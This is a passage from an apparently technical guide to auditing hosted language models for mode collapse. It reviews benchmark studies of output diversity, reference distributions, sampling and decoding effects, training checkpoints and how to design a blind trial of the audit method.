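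Anthropic's limits restrict an audit's spending more than its schedule. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three sets of standard limits. The lowest allows 100,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2, or 200 responses of 500 tokens. At that rate, the smaller design takes at least 50 minutes and the larger one a little over four hours. New customers may start with lower limits, and a sudden burst of requests can trigger errors even within the limits. At full price, the larger design exceeds the monthly spending caps on both the Start tier ($500) and the Build tier ($1,000).

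Batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests at once and collects the responses later, halves the price. The two designs then cost $102 and $522, and the larger one fits within the Build tier's cap. A batch can hold 100,000 requests, and according to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, most batches finish within an hour and any unfinished after 24 hours expire. The auditor should submit several batches on different days to spread the draws over time. Batch requests may run on different machines or at different times from ordinary ones. If the audit concerns what users of the ordinary service receive, the auditor should collect a small sample both ways and test whether the two distributions differ before relying on the discount.

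## What studies of hosted models have found

Researchers who repeatedly sample hosted models usually find that a few answers account for most of the responses. But their study designs differ greatly. One group sent the same prompt up to 512 times, while another sent hundreds of differently worded prompts about once each. The same model could look repetitive in the first design and varied in the second.

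### The puzzles in ModeBench

ModeBench gives the most direct evidence on repetition because its programs identify the mode of each correct answer, which avoids most of the difficulty of sorting free text. d'Aliberti and colleagues built five kinds of task, each at five levels of difficulty. The table describes the easiest level of each.

| Task | What the model has to do | What defines a mode | Known modes per problem (average and range) |
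|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in the missing colours | The completed colouring | 6.3 (4–12) |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The structure of the calculation | 4.5 (2–8) |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The list of divisors | 229 (16–1,512) |
| MathIR | Pick steps from a menu to solve an equation | The equations along the way | 5 |
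| PantryPlan | Pick ingredients that can meet nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 (8–40) |

In MathIR, a model can solve x/2 − 9 = −1 by adding 9 and then doubling, or by doubling first and then adding 18. Both routes give x = 16, but they count as two modes because they pass through different equations. In Countdown, the order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter but their grouping does, so (3 + 6) + 9 and 3 + (6 + 9) count as two ways to reach 18, although most people would call them one calculation. The lists of known modes may also be incomplete, since the program accepts valid answers that are not on them.

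### Seven hosted models, eight draws per problem

d'Aliberti and colleagues sent each of seven hosted models 128 problems per task at each of the three easiest levels, eight times each, which gave 15,360 responses per model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they used medium reasoning effort, no tools and a fresh request every time. Default settings and reasoning systems differ between providers, so the results compare services, not models alone. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were not among the seven.

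The table gives each model's average pairwise correct-mode diversity and the corresponding effective number of modes.

| Model | Pairwise correct-mode diversity | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 |

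All seven models average fewer than 1.5 effective modes, but the tasks behind those averages are very different. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.531 on the easiest PantryPlan problems, or about 2.1 effective modes, and zero on MathIR at the two harder levels. On the hardest of the three graph colouring sets, 95.1% of its pairs matched, whereas an even choice among the known colourings would have given about 19%. Across all five tasks, the share of matching pairs rose from 74.0% at the first level (with an interval of 71.9% to 76.1%) to 84.5% at the third (82.8% to 86.2%). Harder problems may not have caused this rise, because the wording of some prompts also changed between levels.

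The averages cover the 13 of 15 combinations of task and level in which every model solved at least 30 problems more than once. The other two were the harder Python sets, on which Claude Opus 5 refused almost every request. When d'Aliberti and colleagues dropped the system message and asked directly for the expression, Claude Opus 5's Python refusals fell from 2,454 to three. Eight draws then contained about 1.4 or 1.5 modes, so the refusals had hidden little variety. The same change cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the easiest Python problems from 89.8% to 20.9%, partly because it more often wrapped its answers in formatting that the checker rejects.

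The hosted models together solved 99.1% of the questions, with an average diversity of 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.570 for diversity but solved only 27.3% of the questions. High accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee diversity, but the small model's diversity score is less impressive than it looks, because guessing can also produce a high score. A PantryPlan answer includes or excludes each of six ingredients, so there are 64 possible answers, of which about 18 are valid. Random guesses would be right about 28% of the time and have a diversity of about 0.94. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models in the study, scored 0.91 on this task before any training on it.

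### Asking 512 times

D'Aliberti and colleagues looked for rarer modes by sampling GPT-5.6 Sol 512 times on each of 32 problems per task and level, for a total of 245,760 responses. The next table gives their averages for four of the tasks.

| Task | Distinct correct modes in 512 draws | Known modes | Modes added by the last 256 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.53, 2.63 and 1.72 at levels 1, 2 and 3 | About 6 at level 1 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
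| MathIR | 1.91, 1.00 and 0.97 | At least 5 | About zero at levels 2 and 3 |
| Python factors | 3.75, 1.44 and 1.34 | About 222, 336 and 355 | At most 0.07 at levels 2 and 3 |
| PantryPlan | 4.88 to 6.91 | About 16 to 17 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

The last column gives an estimate of the missing mass. If 256 further draws add 0.07 modes on average, each draw had about a 0.03% chance of showing a new one. On the harder Python problems, the hundreds of valid solutions that GPT-5.6 Sol had not yet produced therefore had a combined probability of about 0.03%. For graph colouring the figure is at most about 0.1%. The curves do not flatten for PantryPlan, where the last 256 draws still added more than half a mode per problem.

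The prompts explain some of this concentration. The MathIR prompts at the two harder levels include guidance on the order of operations. d'Aliberti and colleagues removed this guidance for 16 problems per level and sampled each problem 64 times. Eight correct responses from GPT-5.6 Sol then contained an average of about 0.87 more modes at both levels, a large change for a model that had shown only one mode. GPT-5.4 gained 0.79 modes at level 2 and 0.20 at level 3, and the results for Grok 4.3 were inconclusive. The harder Python prompts included a worked example, which may have had a similar effect.

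### Temperature, reasoning and mixing models

D'Aliberti and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning off at five temperatures on 480 problems. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the average number of distinct correct modes in eight draws from 0.67 to 1.15, a gain of 0.473 with an interval of 0.417 to 0.529. The share of correct responses fell from 62.1% to 55.9%. Some of the gain came from solving more problems at least once, as that share rose from 65.6% to 79.4%. Most of it came from additional solutions to the same problem, since subtracting those shares from the averages leaves 0.02 modes beyond the first at temperature 0 and 0.35 at temperature 2.

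Raising Grok 4.3's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 made no clear difference to its number of modes. The same change made Kimi K3 run to the token limit in 696 of 960 responses, and its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 21.3%. For small models that had already collapsed in training, no temperature up to 2 raised pairwise diversity above 0.021 on any task where diversity could be measured.

Turning reasoning off lowered the number of distinct correct modes in all five services tested, partly because they solved fewer problems. Among correct responses, variety rose for Grok 4.3 (from 0.154 to 0.364) and Kimi K3 (from 0.293 to 0.426) but fell for GPT-5.6 Sol (from 0.226 to 0.145).

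Mixing two models helped less than the main text of d'Aliberti and colleagues' paper implies. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they compared a mixture of four responses from each model with eight responses from either model alone. Every mixture contained more distinct solutions than the average of its two models, by 0.115 to 0.266 modes. Only ten of the 21 mixtures contained more than the more varied model alone, and the intervals support the difference for nine of those. Someone who already knows which model is more varied may gain nothing by adding the other.

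### The training experiment

The hosted results show that outputs are concentrated, but not why. Evidence on the cause comes from d'Aliberti and colleagues, who trained open models on 384 problems per task, rewarding only correct answers, and tested them on 128 new ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms: GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO, and MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are rare. Each run made eight passes through the problems, and they ran each combination of algorithm and task with five random seeds.

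Pairwise diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations, although the set of problems in each average could change during training. A follow-up on graph colouring and PantryPlan avoided this by counting only problems that a model had solved at least twice both before and after training, using 64 new responses per problem. Under Dr. GRPO, diversity fell in all 30 runs, across all three models tested and both tasks.

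The experiment also indicates that the loss is avoidable. The method that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose stores one correct example of each mode it finds and keeps training the model on all of them equally. Adding it to Dr. GRPO for Qwen2.5-3B raised average diversity by 0.134 and the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 27.9 percentage points. A strong KL penalty also preserved diversity, but models trained with it sometimes solved far fewer problems. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the penalty kept PantryPlan diversity at 0.931, but the model solved only 20.7% of MathIR problems within eight attempts, compared with 81.6% under the storage method.

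This is good evidence that rewarding correctness alone can narrow a small model's answers on short puzzles. It makes the same explanation plausible for hosted models, though their developers train them on far more varied tasks and don't publish the details.

### Open-ended questions

Puzzles with a checkable answer are a small part of what people ask chatbots. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, includes requests for stories, product descriptions and hypothetical scenarios. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

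They tested more than 70 models on 100 of the queries. At a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.9, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They measured similarity with embeddings rather than a mode rule. When they raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely tokens to how confident the model is, the share above 0.8 was still 61.2%.

Two responses can have a similarity of 0.8 and still give different answers. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, using up to 50 of the Infinity-Chat prompts. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from a shared topic and format. But their pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as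 the pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity probably comes from repeated ideas.

The number of clusters found in metaphors about time depends on the method. Jiang and colleagues originally described the responses as forming two clusters, around a river and a weaver, and now describe two visible regions in a two-dimensional plot. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected metaphors about 11 other topics, and one clustering method applied to the embeddings found between 22 and 41 clusters per topic. They then had a language model label what each metaphor about time compared it to. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the effective number of comparisons at order 1 was 1.86. Two responses drawn at random from this pool would both be river metaphors about 72% of the time. The labels group river metaphors that embeddings separate because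 of their wording, so they are the better guide if a mode is defined by what time is compared to.

The topic of time was also an unusually favourable example for the claim of collapse. It was the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues chose before collecting data, as measured by average similarity within each model. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety as measured by embeddings, so the default responses understate how much variety a user can get on request.

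NoveltyBench uses a mode rule for open-ended answers. Its averages for the two Llama models, 6.74 and 5.24 distinct responses out of ten, are much higher than ModeBench's. This difference doesn't show that open-ended prompts produce more variety in general, because the two benchmarks tested different models and NoveltyBench's count includes poor answers, which ModeBench would reject.

### Facts and explanations

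Wright and colleagues asked how many different factual claims a model makes about a topic when people ask about it in many ways. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families. For each of 155 topics, they used 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, both with and without text retrieved from web pages. They kept the temperature at 1.0 and top_p at 0.9. They reported about 1.7 million responses, so each model apparently answered each prompt about once in each condition, which would give 1.67 million.

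A program split the responses into claims and grouped those that entailed each other. After rarefaction, GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 web search results. Retrieved text added about 656 claims on average. Newer releases were generally more diverse, except in the Qwen family.

The study sampled about one response per prompt, so it can't measure repetition within a prompt, but it describes the range of information that many users would see collectively. The totals probably include some matching claims that were wrongly counted as distinct, since an automated check found that about 14% of the similar claims left outside a group belonged in it.

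Kirsten and colleagues sampled explanations by asking leading models, ten times each, to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but every response used Euclid's. Ten identical responses are weak evidence about rarer proofs, because a model that gave some other proof 25% of the time would still use Euclid's ten times in a row in about 6% of samples (0.75^10). The result shows that Euclid's proof is the usual answer, but it doesn't establish that the others have almost disappeared.

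### Comparing the studies

| Study | Draws | What counts as a match | Reference | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d'Aliberti and colleagues (ModeBench) | 8 per problem, or 512 for one model | Same solution, as computed by a program | Known solutions | 1.17 to 1.47 effective modes in hosted models |
| Jiang and colleagues (Infinity-Chat) | 50 per prompt | No rule, only embedding similarity | Responses to unrelated prompts | Average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases |
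| Schaeffer and colleagues (metaphors about time) | 50 per model | Same comparison, as labelled by a language model | No human baseline | A river in 85.1% of single-metaphor responses |
| Zhang and colleagues (NoveltyBench) | 10 per prompt | Judgement of a trained classifier | Other models | 6.74 distinct responses for a 1B model, 5.24 for an 8B model |
| Wright and colleagues | About 1 per prompt, 200 prompts per topic | Claims that entail each other | Web search results | 2,621 effective claims for GPT-5, 3,110 for search |
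| Kirsten and colleagues (proofs) | 10 per model | Same proof strategy | At least 200 known proofs | Only Euclid's proof |

Studies have found conflicting evidence on whether larger models are less diverse. Wright and colleagues found that, compared with medium-sized models, small models produced about 219 more effective claims per topic and large models about 186 fewer. They suggest that large models memorise more, which narrows what they write about a topic. The two Llama results from NoveltyBench also suggest that larger models are less diverse. But d'Aliberti and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict diversity on ModeBench.

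Differences in how the studies treat errors may explain much of this difference. Small models make more mistakes, and mistakes tend to vary. Wright and colleagues did not check whether claims were true, so a small model that invented a different date in each response would score as more diverse. NoveltyBench's count of distinct responses also ignores quality, and the smaller Llama model had the lower utility. ModeBench removes wrong answers before measuring diversity. Removing the false claims from Wright and colleagues' data would test directly whether the small models were still more diverse.

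Sample size is a less likely explanation, because ModeBench's estimates of pairwise diversity are unbiased and rarefaction reduces sample-size bias in Wright and colleagues' results. Rarefaction can't remove the effect of response length, however. A model that writes longer answers has more room for unusual details, which would raise its diversity even at equal coverage.

The studies also seem to conflict on whether newer models are more diverse. OpenAI's models became more diverse from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 in Wright and colleagues' data. In ModeBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 5 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8. Two pairs of releases are too few to establish a trend, and both findings could be correct. A newer model might contain more information about a topic and vary its answer more when the wording of the prompt changes, but repeat the same answer more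 often when the wording stays the same.

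## Telling mode collapse from other causes of low diversity

A repeat probability of 0.87 shows that a model repeats itself, but to call this mode collapse, an auditor has to compare it with a reference distribution and rule out other causes. The best reference is the same model before post-training. Providers of hosted services rarely offer that version, so outsiders have to use substitutes, each of which supports a different claim.

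### Lists and stated distributions

If a task has a complete list of equally correct answers, the auditor can compare the responses with an even spread over the list. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked models to name a US state, and the models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. This shows that the models strongly prefer some correct answers, but not that post-training reduced their diversity. People don't mention all 50 states equally often, so a model before post-training probably wouldn't either. The researchers therefore compared the responses with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. That is closer to what a model might have learned, although the developers of closed models don't disclose their training data.

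A prompt can also state the distribution, for example by asking for one roll of a fair die. Each face should then come up one time in six, so the repeat probability should be 1/6. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports tests of this kind on GPT-4o, with 200 calls per prompt. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. When asked for A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time.

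A model that fails such a test may never have been able to pass it, so failure doesn't prove that training removed anything. Jang and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models on five stated distributions, measuring the total variation distance from the target. On an even five-way choice, a perfect sampler would average about 0.06 from chance alone. The tuned models averaged 0.34 to 0.54, but the base models already averaged 0.19 to 0.20. Failure also provides little evidence about diversity in stories or advice, where nobody asks the model to randomise.

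### Human answers, and models that spread too widely

For most prompts, the natural reference is how people answer. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide a model's repeat probability by that of people answering the same question. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is over-dispersed, spreading its answers more widely than people do. If the reference probabilities in the five-mode example came from human answers, the concentrated model would have a ratio of 0.867/0.275, or 3.2, and a model that gave each mode a probability of 0.20 would have a ratio of 0.73.

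The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from the Qwen family. Each prompt in the first set described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a question from one of three social surveys. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while Qwen3.5-2B's was close to 1. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of whole programs, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models below 1 and both Gemma models above it. Some of the extra spread in the Qwen models may consist of mistakes, because the human programs had all passed as correct, whereas the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

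A short calculation shows why errors can push the ratio either way. Write pᵢ for the human probability of mode i and pᵢ + bᵢ for the model's. The model's repeat probability is then

Σ pᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ + Σ bᵢ²

The last term always adds repetition. The middle term is negative when the model takes probability away from common answers. For the model with five equal modes, the three terms are 0.275, −0.150 and 0.075, which sum to 0.20.

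Fine-tuning on human survey answers brought all twelve combinations of model and survey to within 10% of a ratio of 1, once the models had seen more than about 3,000 examples. Low variety is therefore not built into language models, and an auditor should test for ratios both above and below 1. But a ratio of 1 doesn't mean a model gives the same answers as people, and it isn't always the right goal. Someone who asks a model to speak for a survey group wants that group's spread of opinion, but someone who asks for a recommendation may not want the answers to vary as much as different people's advice would.

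### Earlier versions and open relatives

An auditor who sampled the same service a year ago can sample it again to test whether variety has fallen. If it has, the cause may be new weights, a new system prompt or a new filter. Finding no change doesn't rule out mode collapse, because the earlier version had also been through post-training and may already have collapsed.

Comparing the base and tuned versions of an open-weight model from the same developer shows how a similar training recipe can affect diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that, in its Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 comparisons, larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models generally told less varied ones. If the same pattern holds for the hosted model, a smaller open-weight model will understate how much diversity the hosted model lost in tuning.

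| Reference | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of equally correct answers | The service strongly prefers some correct answers | An even spread may never have been realistic |
| Stated distribution | The service doesn't follow the instruction | Base models fail some of these tests too |
| Human answers | The service repeats itself more, or less, than people do | A population's spread may not be the right goal |
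| Earlier version of the service | Variety changed between two dates | The provider may have changed more than the weights |
| Open-weight relative | A similar recipe reduced variety elsewhere | Size and training data may differ |

### Rival explanations

Even with a good reference, something other than training may explain the repetition. The next table lists the main alternative causes and the tests an outsider can run.

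| Explanation | Test through an API | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has few good answers | Collect other answers from people or models, and have judges rate them without knowing the source | Judges may disagree about what counts as equally good |
| Decoding settings favour the likeliest tokens | Raise the temperature | No direct test exists on services that fix it |
| A hidden system prompt narrows the answers | Compare the same model on two platforms | Both platforms may add the same instructions |
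| A filter removes some answers | Count refusals, and ask for the missing answers by name | A filter that silently replaces a response leaves no trace |
| Training removed wrong answers | Measure variety among correct responses only | The size of the loss, without an earlier model |

Asking for a missing answer by name is easy and often informative. If mode E is a metaphor that compares time to a thief, the auditor can ask for that metaphor. A normal reply shows that no filter blocks the answer outright. A refusal is harder to interpret because it could come from a filter or from the model's own training.

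No test can show conclusively whether a hidden system prompt is causing low diversity. An auditor can ask for unusual answers and see whether variety rises, but it might rise even if the provider had not asked for conventional ones. The auditor can therefore only describe the result as a property of the service, including any hidden instructions.

It is easier to test whether decoding causes low diversity when a service reveals token probabilities. Jang and colleagues read them for GPT-4o and found that on some prompts the most likely token was over a million times as likely as the second (a difference of more than 14 in natural log probability). Producing a 70/30 split between the two tokens would take a temperature of about 17, but the API's maximum was 2. The probabilities were therefore already concentrated before the software picked a token.

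Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, trace the often disappointing results of raising the temperature to two faults in a model's token probabilities. Order calibration fails when the model ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones, so any cutoff either excludes valid tokens or admits invalid ones. Shape calibration fails when a few valid tokens take almost all the probability, even though the others are just as good.

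One experiment separated the two faults by using tasks with a known set of valid answers, such as naming a US state, and calculating the probability of every valid answer. At each step, the sampling software received the number of valid tokens and kept that many from the top of the ranking. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this produced only valid states and covered them evenly at the best temperature. The model had therefore ranked the tokens correctly, and the fault was in the shape of the probability distribution. The same method did less well on random digits, which suggests that the ranking was also at fault there.

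Small imbalances also multiply over a long response. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealised model in which the valid tokens rank first and the probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If almost every response must be valid, each position with a choice at least halves the share of valid answers that the model effectively uses. For three random digits, the model effectively uses at most about 125 of the 1,000 possible answers.

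Their account explains how low variety arises as a model generates text, but leaves to later work which part of training causes it. Base models failed some of Jang and colleagues' tests, which suggests that poor calibration partly predates post-training. An auditor's temperature test can miss a valid answer that the model still ranks fairly high, because raising the temperature shifts probability mostly to nonsense. The diagnostics that would reveal this require token probabilities.

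### What the Olmo 3 checkpoints revealed

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras's study of Olmo 3 shows how much an auditor could learn with full access. The developers of Olmo 3 released the model after every stage of post-training, for three separate lines of training that start from one base model. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with about 7 billion parameters:

- Think, which reasons before answering, has three checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, came next, followed by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.
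- Instruct, which answers directly, also has three. It started from Think's first checkpoint and went through the same kinds of training, with examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero has six checkpoints. Each went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top_p of 0.95, and removed the reasoning before measuring anything. The 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, following instructions, stories and contested questions. The researchers measured variety of meaning as the average embedding distance between responses. The next table gives the change in this distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

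| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The final Think and Instruct models would look almost equally repetitive to an outsider, but they lost diversity in different ways. Nearly all of Think's loss came in fine-tuning. Instruct regained some diversity when it trained on broader data, then lost it again in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, and two teacher models could well produce a narrow set of examples. But Instruct also started from a different checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. All the models were also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At 1.0, the base model would probably have been more varied and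 the measured losses larger.

They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the low variety. They made the Think models answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers, but variety hardly changed on most tasks. An outsider can try a similar test where a service lets customers turn reasoning off, though the effect on variety differed between services for the hosted models in ModeBench.

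For an auditor, the study is most useful because it separates variety lost when a model makes fewer mistakes from variety lost among correct answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety among all responses and again among correct ones. Suppose variety fell from 0.30 to 0.10 among all responses and from 0.22 to 0.10 among correct ones. The fall of 0.12 among correct responses would be 60% of the total fall of 0.20, and the other 40% would reflect the removal of errors. In the study, the fall among correct responses ranged from 83.4% of the total for following format instructions to less than 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with mathematics at 57% to 64%. Attributing the whole drop to mode collapse would therefore overstate the collapse somewhat on format instructions and greatly on HumanEval.

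The split has the same weakness as other measures that use only correct responses. Hard problems that the base model rarely solves may count only toward the later model's average.

Each of these percentages is a difference between two models on the same prompts, so an outsider with API access to only the finished model can't compute them. Checkpoints also let researchers run experiments on cause. Jang and colleagues took the change in weights between a base model and its tuned version and applied a quarter of it, half of it and so on. For Qwen2.5, the distance from the stated distributions rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. Since only the weights differed, the prompt and decoding settings can't explain the rise.

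### Are the missing answers still reachable?

An outsider can check whether the missing answers still exist in the tuned model, even without being able to restore the base model. One way is verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several responses at once, each with a probability. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied with this method as with a direct request.

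They explain the original loss by typicality bias, a human preference for familiar text. In their model, a human rating equals the response's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, plus noise. They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses whose correctness human raters had scored equally, and obtained 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A positive α means that raters preferred the more typical response. Putting this rating into the reward-weighted target raises every reference probability to the power

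γ = 1 + α/β

before the true reward has any effect. With γ at 2 and five answers of equal quality, the reference probabilities of A to E become 0.58, 0.23, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. A small preference for the familiar can therefore break a tie between equally good answers.

The estimate shows a real tendency in the ratings, but some of what α measures could be quality, because two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clearer writing may be more typical. Preference data can't explain diversity lost before training uses any. In the researchers' own test on the Tulu 3 models, the diversity of directly requested poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so more than two-thirds of the drop came before DPO. An outsider couldn't confirm typicality bias from samples, because if each mode were a single token, a hidden temperature of 0.5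 would change the probabilities exactly as a γ of 2 would.

In the same test, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. This qualifies the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues, who tested removing reasoning but not prompts that ask for variety, that inference-time changes alone cannot fix the collapse. But *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that asking for several stories in one conversation narrowed the gap to the base model without closing it.

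An obvious objection to verbalized sampling is that it measures a different prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that "different prompts collapse to different modes". Someone who asks for one joke doesn't receive the spread of jokes that the model would give someone who asks for a list. The difference can be very large. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.3-70B's choice of flight destinations and found a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.61 to 0.64 between them, where 0 means identical distributions.

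A model's stated probabilities may still be accurate estimates of how people answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. Its estimates had an average total variation distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when they asked it to play 100 individual respondents and counted the answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions when asked to describe them than when researchers sampled individual answers. The accuracy of these descriptions doesn't show how often a model will give each answer itself.

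The stated probabilities may not be what makes verbalized sampling work, either. When people rated pairs of jokes for variety on a scale from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. For stories, asking for a plain list hardly helped, but adding probabilities did. On questions with many short answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling covered about as many answers as asking for all of them, and sometimes fewer for GPT-4o.

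An auditor can therefore use verbalized sampling as a follow-up and report its results separately from the ordinary draws. If D and E appear in the lists, the model can still produce them, but the original prompt has made them rare. If they don't appear, the result is inconclusive, because the lists may have been too short or other answers may be more likely. Finding D and E in the lists doesn't prove collapse either, since the base model might also have given them only when asked for a list.

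### Testing the audit itself

An auditor can only learn how often the method gives the wrong verdict by trying it on models with a known history, such as open-weight checkpoints. Someone else would put pairs of checkpoints behind an API that looks like a commercial one, with random names and no indication of which came first. The auditor would run the full procedure and submit the verdicts before learning what the models were.

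Existing checkpoints supply most of the cases:

- For real losses, the Olmo 3 base model and its finished Think or Instruct version.
- For little or no loss, the same checkpoint twice, or the base model and the RL-Zero version trained to follow instructions, which kept 99% of the base model's variety on average.
- For losses of different sizes, the partly applied weight changes that Jang and colleagues used.
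- For rival explanations, one checkpoint with a lower temperature, a hidden system prompt or an output filter on one side.

The organisers should take several thousand draws from each model to decide which pairs show a real loss of variety, because further training doesn't always reduce it. The false-alarm rate is the share of pairs without a real loss that the auditor calls collapsed, and the detection rate is the share of real losses that the auditor finds. Estimating either rate well requires a fair number of pairs. An auditor who raises no false alarms on 20 pairs without a real loss could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 14%, and ruling out a rate above 5% takes about 60 such pairs with no false alarms. If the auditor finds 45 of 50 real losses, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

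Base models are hard to disguise because they often ignore instructions and keep generating text after the answer. The organisers could use prompts that only need continuing, such as the opening of a story, and cut every response to the same length. They could also compare models from two stages of tuning.

The results of Jang and colleagues show what such a trial might reveal, although theirs was not blind. A model failed a test if the total variation distance between its outputs and a stated distribution exceeded 0.20. The tuned models failed 14 of 15 tests and the base models failed six of 15. If failure were taken as a sign that post-training had reduced variety, the detection rate would be 93% and the false-alarm rate 40%. All six false alarms came from two uneven five-way distributions. Without those two, the tuned models would fail eight of nine tests and the base models none. But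 anyone who dropped the two distributions after seeing the results would need to test new models to confirm the improvement.

None of the diversity studies described so far reports a blind trial of this kind, and it is unclear whether anyone else has run one. Gao and colleagues measured how often their test detected a swapped or altered model, which is a related but easier task. Good results on open models would only partly carry over to hosted services, because those may be much larger and may include reasoning, hidden instructions and filters that the trial left out.

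### Providers that recognise an audit

Everything above assumes that the auditor receives the same service as other customers. A provider could in principle recognise an audit and respond to it differently, and training on published test prompts could change the answers to those prompts without anyone intending to deceive. An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping some prompts private, making them resemble ordinary requests, and comparing the results with responses that ordinary users have agreed to share. These steps cannot prove equal treatment, so an audit that matters for regulation would need an agreement with the provider and a way to inspect its records.

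### What more access would settle

Several of the open questions would need only a little help from the provider.

| Added access | Question it would settle | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, with reasoning off | Is a short answer already rare before the software picks a token? | Long answers, and answers given after reasoning |
| Control of temperature | Do the usual settings hide answers that the model could give? | Why those answers are rare |
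| A version without hidden instructions or filters | Do they cause the repetition? | What training did |
| The base checkpoint | Did post-training reduce variety, and by how much among correct answers? | Which stage was responsible |
| A checkpoint from every stage | At which stage did variety fall? | Which part of the data or method caused it |

Log-probabilities are less useful than they may appear from the table when an answer takes more than one token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* estimates that calculating a full distribution over 300 airport codes would take 300 to 900 runs of the model, and notes that most APIs return only the few most likely tokens at each step.

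The base checkpoint would be the most useful, since it is the only item that would let an auditor both show that diversity was lost and distinguish that loss from the removal of errors. A provider that didn't want to release the weights could run the auditor's prompts on the base model and return the responses. The auditor would then have to trust that the responses came from the right model, and would need prompts that a base model can answer, such as text to continue or a few worked examples followed by a new case.
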